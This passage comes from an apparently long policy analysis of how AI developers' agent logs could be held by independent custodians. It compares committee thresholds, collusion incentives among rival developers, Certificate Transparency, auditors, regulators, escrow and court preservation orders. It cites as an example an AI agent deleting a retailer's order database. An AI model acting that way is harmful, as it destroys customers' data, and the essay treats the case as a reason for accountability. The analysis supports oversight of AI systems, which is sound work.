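A developer that sits on its own committee weakens the committee's protection and adds little. With t = 3 and K = 5, seven custodians can withstand two colluders. If the developer holds one seat, the committee can tolerate only one corrupt member among the six outsiders, and if the developer holds two, it can tolerate none. Those seats don't help the investigator, because the developer has the log anyway and its signature doesn't show that anyone else does.

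### Competitors as custodians

If rival developers hold the log and the developer that owns it is not on the committee, the certificate regains much of its value. It proves that at least K other companies have said they hold the batch, and that developer can no longer hide the batch alone.

Rival developers would bring expertise to the role. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list four qualities that a government body needs to receive safety information from developers: the security to protect it, the technical competence to understand it, the capacity to act on it, and independence. A rival developer would probably do better than most universities on security and technical competence. It might also help check whether logs are complete, which custodians normally cannot do. An engineer whose own agents produce a filter verdict for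 every command would notice if a competitor's log contained no verdicts, provided she could read it.

A rival also has a motive to disclose what a log contains. If one company's agent had deleted an order database, a retailer choosing between that agent and a competitor's would want to know, and the competitor would want to tell it. A university has no comparable reason to push for a log's release.

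A copy that lets a rival check a developer's log also reveals the developer's trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers exchange reports of risks, harms and safeguards, but give commercially sensitive details of how they build and deploy models only to governments. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two categories overlap, and a deployment log contains both almost throughout.

Developers also share a reputation. If one company reveals that a competitor's agent destroyed a customer's data, journalists and regulators will ask whether the revealing company's agents have done the same. Suppose exposing the competitor would bring in $120 million of new business, but the extra scrutiny would cost $50 million. The net gain is $70 million, before considering that the competitor also holds the company's logs.

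### How long mutual silence can last

Two developers, A and B, each hold readable copies of the other's logs. As long as neither exposes the other, each saves an amount s every period, say a quarter. If each has a 10% chance per quarter of an incident whose exposure would cost it $100 million, s is $10 million.

One quarter, A finds something damaging in B's logs. Exposing it would bring A a one-time gain, g. B would retaliate by no longer covering for A, starting in the next quarter. How much this matters to A depends on δ, the weight that A gives to the next quarter compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next quarter is worth 90 cents to A now, a dollar in the quarter after that is worth 81 cents, and so on. By exposing B, A therefore loses

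δs + δ²s + δ³s + … = δs / (1 − δ)

A has no reason to break the silence if

g ≤ δs / (1 − δ)

With s = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90, so A stays silent unless exposure would gain it more than $90 million. In the example above, the net gain was $70 million, so A would stay silent.

| Weight on the next quarter (δ) | Largest gain A will forgo, if s = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 40 |
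| 0.9 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 190 |

The condition shows when silence can last, but A and B could also both expose everything from the start. To stay silent together, each company only has to notice that the other has said nothing so far. This doesn't require a bribe, a meeting or even a message, so a reward for reporting corrupt offers would uncover nothing.

Under the formula, replacing custodians from time to time would also make silence less attractive. If there is a 20% chance each quarter that a new custodian replaces B, and the replacement would not punish A for what it did to B, the effective weight on the next quarter falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the limit drops from 90 to about 26. However, large AI companies also deal with each other as customers, suppliers and investors, so B could retaliate long after it had left the committee.

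A penalty for refusing a lawful request also works. If staying silent would cost A a $60 million stake, a gain of just over $30 million is enough to make it answer. Even without a penalty, a careful developer is harder to keep silent because it has little to hide. With s = 1, its limit is only 9. Silence is therefore most stable among companies that all have frequent incidents, where an investigator most needs one of them to answer.

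### Why full copies resist silence better

With six rivals instead of one, the chance of disclosure depends heavily on the format of the logs. Suppose each rival independently has a 20% chance of gaining enough from exposure to disclose the log. If all six hold full readable copies, any one of them can disclose it, and the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If the log is sealed and opening it takes four shares, at least four rivals must want it opened at the same time, which has a chance of about 1.7%. With three shares, the chance is about 10%.

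In practice, the rivals' gains would be correlated. A very serious incident might make exposure worthwhile for all of them, and fear of new regulation might keep all of them quiet. But the difference remains. A defector with one share also takes a risk when it looks for partners, because the rival it approaches may warn the developer.

Full copies also make it harder to identify who leaked. If B can't tell which of six custodians released its log, it can't punish that one alone, although it could still retaliate against all of them.

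The format that makes it hardest for custodians to withhold the log also gives competing developers access to each other's trade secrets. It allows selective leaks too. A rival could publish the entry in which the agent deletes the database and leave out the one in which the retailer's employee told it to. The Merkle proof would confirm that the published entry was genuine, but readers wouldn't know what was missing.

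One compromise is for rivals to store complete sealed copies while outsiders hold the key shares. This still uses the rivals' secure storage, and any one of them can hand the sealed log to the investigator even if the others refuse. But the rivals could no longer check the contents or decide by themselves to expose a competitor, so this design gives up their expertise and most of their motive.

### How Certificate Transparency handles the same problem

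Certificate authorities, the companies that issue website certificates, also run some of the public logs used to detect wrongly issued ones. A website certificate, which is unrelated to the kind that custodians sign, lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. A careless or hacked authority might issue a certificate for a bank's address to a thief. Under Certificate Transparency, website certificates go into public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request. The log's operator gives the authority a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate.

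DigiCert, for example, is a certificate authority that also runs logs, and Google, which makes the Chrome browser, has run logs too. Under the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a website certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. At least two of the timestamps must come from different operators, so a certificate authority that runs its own logs still needs a timestamp from another operator's log.

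Chrome enforces the rule itself. If an authority fails to log a certificate, the certificate fails the browser's check, though Chrome does not fine the authority. AnyTrust treats an uncertified batch in much the same way. Chrome's team is also reluctant to make exceptions. DeBlasio (2026), in *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements*, refused one request for a delay, partly because the team had only the requester's assurances by which to assess the effect on users.

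In the early days of Certificate Transparency, there were so few log operators that Google required at least one timestamp from a log of its own, according to *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022). Chrome began auditing timestamps in March 2021. A year later, *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that Chrome would instead require timestamps from two different operators. A new committee for AI logs might likewise need one especially trusted member until it has enough others and a way to check them.

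Chrome has also planned for logs to fail. When it began accepting a new type of log, it still required one timestamp from an older type, because several of the new, relatively untested logs might have failed at once (DeBlasio 2025, *Discussion*). Seven custodians that all run the same software could also fail together, even if they have nothing else in common. If Chrome retires a log, its earlier timestamps can still count, as long as the website's certificate has at least one other timestamp from a log in good standing. A browser that hasn't received an updated list of logs for 70 days stops enforcing the timestamp rule, so an old list doesn't cut users off from ordinary websites.

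A log operator's independence is harder to check than its uptime. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* treats a new operator's application as an assertion that it is organisationally independent of all other operators, and requires it to report any change. Google tests whether logs are available and show everyone the same history, but these tests would not reveal a common owner. Its main sanction is removal, which it may impose at any time and for any reason. This lets Google act quickly, but it also gives a company that has run logs itself a lot of power over other operators.

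Certificate Transparency is good evidence that companies can run logs about their own industry when the rules require separate operators and somebody outside the logs enforces them. It is weaker evidence about mutual silence, because the logs are public. A bank or researcher can search them without the operator's permission, so an operator gains little by covering for another, and s in the silence model is close to zero. AI developers that held one another's confidential logs would have much more to hide, and far fewer people could check the logs.

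### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already gives AI developers a way to exchange confidential safety information. In March 2025, its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share this information. The companies' lawyers helped define what the agreement would cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

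The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) has a narrow scope, with three categories: exploitable flaws in models, threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The deletion of a retailer's database would probably not qualify unless it revealed a flaw that affected other models. Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. The list does not include giving an investigator evidence against the member that supplied the information.

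Within these limits the arrangement seems to work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards. But a new jailbreak threatens every member, so each gains by warning the others, whereas the retailer's log is embarrassing to one company and useful to its competitors.

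The Forum says that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and it advises against designs in which taking part triggers a duty to report. That is sensible advice for encouraging companies to warn each other early. But custody of logs would have to work even when the developer faced all of those consequences, so it could not depend on the developer's willingness to share after an incident. The Forum's legal and technical arrangements for protecting trade secrets might still be a useful starting point.

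Its membership is also too small. If the six members held one another's logs and none voted on its own logs, each developer would have five custodians. A group of five can withstand no more than one colluder if it is to remain secure in every respect. Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic, would be two of the five custodians of Anthropic's logs.

### Antitrust limits

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026 four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry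 to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow its own work for safety, but object to "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability".

These allegations have nothing to do with logs, but a committee of rivals could attract a similar complaint, most obviously when it refused to sign. Suppose six competitors hold a developer's logs, K is 5, and a gate stops the developer's agent whenever a certificate is missing. Any two of the six could shut down a competitor's service by refusing to sign. They might have a good reason, such as a batch that didn't match its root, but the developer could still accuse them of a boycott.

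Competitors could also learn from readable logs who a developer's largest customers were, what they used its agents for and which new products it was testing. They could then adjust their own prices or plans without discussing them. Sealing the logs would remove most of this risk. The size of each batch would still show how fast the developer's business was growing, so the developer might have to pad its batches to a standard length.

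A legal mandate would probably be safer for the companies than a private agreement. Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, discussions between AI companies. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. If a law specified which records go to custodians, when custodians must sign and who may open a log, competitors would have much less to negotiate among themselves.

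### Votes, seats and control of membership

No developer should vote on signing for batches of its own logs, opening them or expelling the custodians who hold them. If shares are dealt separately, the developer's system can leave out the developer's own seat. If the committee uses a joint key, it needs a separate one for each member developer's logs, with shares held only by the other members, because a single key for all logs would give each developer a share of the key to its own records.

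The committee must be large enough to work when one member sits out. Suppose it has eight seats, two for developers A and B and six for outsiders. For A's logs, A sits out and the other seven members vote, so with t = 3 and K = 5 the scheme still works if B and one outsider collude with A. For the logs of a developer with no seat, either A or B, chosen by lot, could sit out so that seven members always vote.

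Industry seats also need a cap. Developers may all prefer silence, so a cautious designer would count every one of them as a colluder. The table shows how many corrupt outsiders the scheme can then withstand in every respect, with the best choice of t and K.

| Custodians who vote | No industry seats | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | none safe |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

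With seven voting members, one industry seat is a reasonable maximum. Two industry seats would still leave the five external members that L2BEAT requires, but all five would then have to be honest. L2BEAT's rule would not be enough by itself, because a competitor is external to the developer and would count towards the five. The cap should also cover companies that depend on a developer, such as a cloud provider that earns much of its revenue from one.

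Somebody other than the developers has to control who becomes a custodian and who is removed. If a developer could choose its custodians, it could pick friendly ones, and if it could dismiss them, they would know that an answer it disliked might get them removed. Google's power to remove a log without giving a reason suits public logs that others can easily replace. Custodians of confidential records should have more protection, because a government or company that wanted a log to stay hidden could otherwise remove whoever was about to release it. A regulator could appoint custodians for fixed terms, and an independent panel could review any proposal to expel one. Developers would pay into a common fund instead of paying custodians directly.

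The same body should test whether the custodians are separate. It could disconnect one custodian at a time, without warning, from the developer and the other custodians, then ask it to sign a test batch and return a stored one. Multichain's nodes would have failed this test if it had included switching off the chief executive's cloud account. Ronin's fifth validator might have passed, so the inspectors should also ask each custodian for a list of everyone who can sign in its name, then try to obtain its signature from the developer's side.

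## Outside custodians and simpler ways to preserve records

If AI developers hold at most one of the seven seats, outsiders have to fill the other six. Every likely candidate depends on a funder and answers to a government, so a designer can only try to choose custodians with different funders and governments. The table gives each candidate's typical position.

| Candidate | Who pays it | Who can pressure it | Can it secure the logs? | What could make it fail along with others |
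|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators | Usually | An order or budget cut from its government |
| National AI security institute | Taxpayers | Ministers, and developers that grant it access to models | Yes | The same order or budget cut |
| Audit firm | Usually the companies it audits | Its largest clients | Yes | A client it shares with other auditors |
| University | Grants, fees and donations | Funders, including AI companies | Some can | A research funder it shares with others |
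| Insurer | Policyholders | Large clients | Yes | A loss that hits the whole industry |
| Cloud provider | Customers, including developers | Its largest customers | Very well | An outage that also stops custodians renting its servers |
| Civil-society group | Donors | Donors and hostile governments | Rarely | A foundation that funds several groups |

National AI security institutes, such as Britain's, have staff who could interpret an agent's log, but they rely on developers for access to models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British institute and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute that helped to open a log embarrassing to a developer might worry about getting even less time with the next model.

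An insurer's motives depend on whose losses it covers. The retailer's insurer would want the log, because the log might help it recover its payout from the developer. The developer's liability insurer would have to pay if the log showed the developer was at fault, so it might prefer the log to stay lost. Some insurers may have no interest either way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions pending requests from insurers about excluding AI risks from their policies.

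A civil-society group has few business ties to developers and might be hard to buy off. It might also want to publish what it holds, but it could learn nothing about a sealed log's contents from one share of the key.

### Auditors as custodians

Audit firms already keep their clients' secrets, and the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord could also take custody of safety logs. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company provides.

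| Level | What auditors can see | What independence requires | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system for a few weeks, mostly from outside | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, and past incidents, over months | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of income, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
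| AAL-3 | All models in full, detailed logs, and any process or decision, over years | Payment from someone other than the audited company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | All of this, with tamper-evident logging throughout and surprise inspections | Several separately chosen teams with no shared dependencies | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at AAL-1 take most of the company's statements at face value, and at AAL-2 they still assume that it is not actively deceiving them. Neither assumption suits a custodian, who has to preserve evidence that the company may want to hide. An audit firm should therefore meet at least the AAL-3 payment rule before it joins the committee.

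A custodian also needs its own copy of the log, but the usual safeguards for trade secrets would keep an auditor from having one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors. Charnock and colleagues list on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts that expire automatically. They also warn that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Sealed logs would largely remove that risk.

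In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Custody could probably start sooner, because a custodian of sealed logs needs the independence of AAL-3 but does not need to inspect models or monitor training.

AAL-3 still depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent. One such auditor who has read a log can report its contents. A regulator that adapted the audit standard for a custody scheme would have to require more than one honest custodian, because a custodian with a single key share cannot open the log alone.

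### The case for government doing the checking

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the US government check developers itself. ARI's main reason is that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet. A company that chooses and pays its own verifier can also favour a lenient one. ARI would bring in private verifiers only once their market could resist capture by the industry.

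The plan has three phases. In the first, government examiners do all the work, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. In the second, an accredited private verifier chosen by the developer examines each area of risk alongside the government. In the third, two private verifiers do most of the examining in each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government conducts some examinations in every phase so that its staff keep their skills and can check the verifiers' work. Throughout, only the government decides whether a developer's safety framework is good enough.

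ARI expects the government to run short of capacity before competence, because examining more developers and models takes more people. Custody would be less affected, since storing another thousand sealed batches takes disk space but hardly any extra staff. The government could therefore keep every developer's logs even if it could not examine every developer.

ARI also writes in its blueprint that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A developer and its users might reasonably hesitate to let the same government have the developer's complete logs. ARI would let an emergency order against a developer take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That safeguard would not work for opening logs, because a developer can restart a model after a mistaken halt, but officials would still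 know what they had read after the order lapsed. A judge should therefore approve the opening first.

### Seven seats can amount to three members

Counting independent custodians is easiest with the joint key described earlier, whose shares the custodians create together. If any four of the seven can open a log (t = 4) and four signatures make a certificate (K = 4), hiding a certified log takes four colluders, whether they act before or after the signatures.

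K = 4 alone offers little protection against split views, so the custodians should sign only the one root per hour that the developer has already published in a public log with outside witnesses. With that addition, it takes four colluders to read a log, hide a certified one or block a certificate.

Suppose the seven committee members are three audit firms paid by the developer, three agencies run by one government, and a university. If the developer can make all three auditors comply by threatening to end their contracts, it needs only the university to reach the four members required to hide a record. The government also needs only the university in addition to its three agencies, and the auditors and agencies together make six. The committee therefore protects logs no better than one with three members, any two of whom can hide a record, although it costs as much to run as any committee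 of seven.

In practice, three such auditors may count as anywhere from one to three members. An auditor that earns 2% of its income from the developer can afford to lose the contract, while one that earns 60% probably cannot. The count also depends on the threat. Three auditors with separate computer systems still count as three against a thief who steals keys. Three agencies of one government may each resist a developer's bribes independently, yet all obey the same minister. A designer should therefore count the members separately for each threat and rely on the lowest count.

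### One possible committee

The committee below has no developers on it and follows the earlier rule that no government should have power over more than two custodians.

| Seat | Custodian | Country | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety regulator | A | Government A |
| 2 | Audit firm with no AI developers as clients | A | Common fund |
| 3 | National AI security institute | B | Government B |
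| 4 | Civil-society group | B | Common fund |
| 5 | University | C | Common fund |
| 6 | Insurer of businesses that use AI agents | C | Its own premiums |
| 7 | University | D | Common fund |

The common fund pays four of the seven custodians, so the committee is less varied than it looks. Developers would finance the fund through a levy, and if they controlled its board, the board could threaten all four with a loss of income. The board alone could then hide the retailer's log, even though it has no seat on the committee.

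To fix this, the fund could pay each custodian in advance for the whole storage period, with no power to take the money back. The same check applies to suppliers. If custodians 2, 4, 5 and 7 kept their key shares on servers rented from one cloud provider, a dishonest administrator there might be able to read or delete all four.

If each custodian had its own funding and servers, the developer would have to win over four custodians one by one, and any of them might report the offer. Two governments could still hide a log if each could command both custodians in its country. Spreading the seats over six countries, with two custodians in one country and one in each of the others, would raise the number of governments needed to three. But agreeing on who may open a log would take longer under six legal systems, and some countries might lack a suitable custodian.

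### A single escrow agent

An escrow agent is a company that holds something for two parties and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. The retailer and the developer could appoint one to receive the AI agent's logs every hour and release them after an incident. The retailer would have one organisation to call, and the developer could not change the contract without the retailer's consent.

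The weakness is that the escrow agent can hide the log on its own. An agent with 50 AI companies as clients and one contract with the retailer has a financial reason to side with the developer. It could also leak the log if it can read it. To prevent that, the developer could encrypt the log so that only the retailer's key opens it, since most of the data is the retailer's. The retailer would still need the agent to release the files before it could read them.

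An escrow contract would be enough for many business customers. It works less well when the victim is not the customer, or when the customer also has something to hide. For example, if the retailer had ignored a warning about the agent's password, both parties to the contract might want the log to be lost.

### A regulator's archive

Unlike an escrow agent, a regulator can demand logs by law and doesn't need the developer's business. It can also open the logs immediately in an emergency. One archive would be cheaper than seven, and its staff could look for patterns across companies, such as several developers' agents deleting databases after the same kind of instruction.

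Access to the logs then depends on one government. A minister who had promoted the use of a developer's product in public services might not want the log of its failure released, and a later government might want to search users' conversations for its own purposes. Splitting the key between the regulator and a court would help prevent such searches, because officials could no longer read logs without a judge's agreement. It would also make it easier to suppress a log, since either body could refuse to open it.

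### Publishing only hashes

Publishing only hashes of the logs is by far the cheapest arrangement and exposes almost nothing about users, but the developer can still withhold the logs themselves.

A published hash can't make a developer produce the log, but a penalty for refusing can partly compensate for this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company denies them access without good reason, as financial auditors already do. A developer that had published a hash would then have to choose between producing the log and letting others assume the worst. Like the legal presumption about missing logs, this penalty works best for minor incidents, and it would also punish a developer that had accidentally lost a disk.

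### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

Courts can already make a company keep records by issuing a preservation order, and the copyright case against OpenAI has tested this on a very large scale. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and a month later asked it to keep ChatGPT's outputs. In January 2025 the Times and other news organisations asked the court to order OpenAI to do so. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order wholesale preservation and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise chats that users wanted deleted.

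By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep such chats without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) then directed it, from that point on, to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. This included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to erase. According to OpenAI, the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most business customers who reached its models through their own software, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention.

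Deleted chats were kept because they might differ from the rest. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) says the judge wanted to find out whether they contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might well delete the conversation.

OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones could add little. It also said the plaintiffs were asking the court to disregard users' privacy on the basis of speculation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025). The judge declined to reconsider the order. OpenAI told users that the order conflicted with its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days, and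 that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data.

The agreement that ended OpenAI's general preservation duty that autumn still required it to keep most of the data it had already set aside and to continue preserving the outputs of certain accounts. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise other companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. Such controls would have let the court issue a narrower order from the start.

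The parties still dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the order. News Plaintiffs (2026), the news organisations in the case, allege in their July motion for sanctions that deletions continued. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations, or 5% of the 20 million in the agreed sample, because it had deleted the originals while the order was in force. They quote the judge as saying in February 2026 that there was an ongoing issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

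The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the district judge will soon consider whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, a question the parties want him to decide without a trial.

The order came more than 16 months after the lawsuit began and could not recover anything already deleted. It also left the logs with OpenAI. Sealed copies held by seven custodians would have prevented most of the dispute over what still existed. But the custodians would also have stored the private chats of millions of people, starting before anyone had sued and lasting longer than four months.

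A party can also use a preservation order to put pressure on its opponent. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the newspaper at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, and it calls the newspaper's litigation tactics aggressive and unreasonable. But it is hard to tell in advance which logs will matter. National Law Review reports that the magistrate judge found even conversations that reproduced none of the plaintiffs' articles relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

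### How the arrangements compare

The table assumes that the committee has seven custodians with genuinely separate backers, a joint key and t = K = 4.

| Arrangement | Withholding | Secrecy | Cost | Speed | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Four custodians must collude | Four must collude to read a log | Highest | Hours, once a court or regulator approves | Custodians can block certificates or leak together |
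| Single escrow agent | The agent alone can withhold | Good if the customer has the key | Low | Hours | The agent may favour its larger client |
| Regulator's archive | One government can withhold | Depends on that government | Moderate | Immediate | Surveillance, or protection of a favoured company |
| Public hashes | The developer alone can withhold | Very good | Very low | Immediate for checking hashes, but gives no log | Little, apart from unfair assumptions about lost logs |
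| Preservation order | The developer can still disobey | The developer keeps the data | High once lawyers argue over it | Months | Excessive demands by an opponent |

### When seven custodians are worth the money

Suppose again that each custodian independently has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt when a serious incident happens and costs $500,000 a year to run. A single archive then fails 10% of the time. With a joint key, published roots and a simple majority for both thresholds, a larger committee fails only if most of its members are corrupt.

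| Custodians | Corrupt members who can hide or read a log | Chance of failure | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | $0.5 million |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | $1.5 million |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | $2.5 million |
| 7 | 4 | 0.27% | $3.5 million |

The first two extra custodians make the most difference. If one serious incident happens each year, going from one custodian to three costs $1 million and lowers the chance of failure by 7.2 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a failure would cause more than about $14 million in harm. Going from three to seven costs another $2 million and lowers the chance by about 2.5 points, which is worthwhile only if a failure would cause more than about $80 million in harm. With one such incident every ten years, both harm thresholds would be ten times as high.

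A single archive does as well as seven custodians if its chance of corruption is no more than 0.27%. Few institutions could credibly promise that, but the 0.27% figure assumes that the committee's members are independent. If there were also a 1% chance of some pressure that would corrupt all seven, the committee's risk would rise to about 1.3%, and a single archive with that risk would match it at a seventh of the price.

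The retailer's order database might be worth a few million dollars. An escrow agent holding sealed logs, plus published hashes, would probably be enough for the retailer, and a regulator could require only that for ordinary business agents. The case for seven custodians is much stronger for agents that run power grids or conduct AI research inside a developer. An incident involving one of those agents could do billions of dollars of damage, and the developer and its government might both want to keep the log closed.
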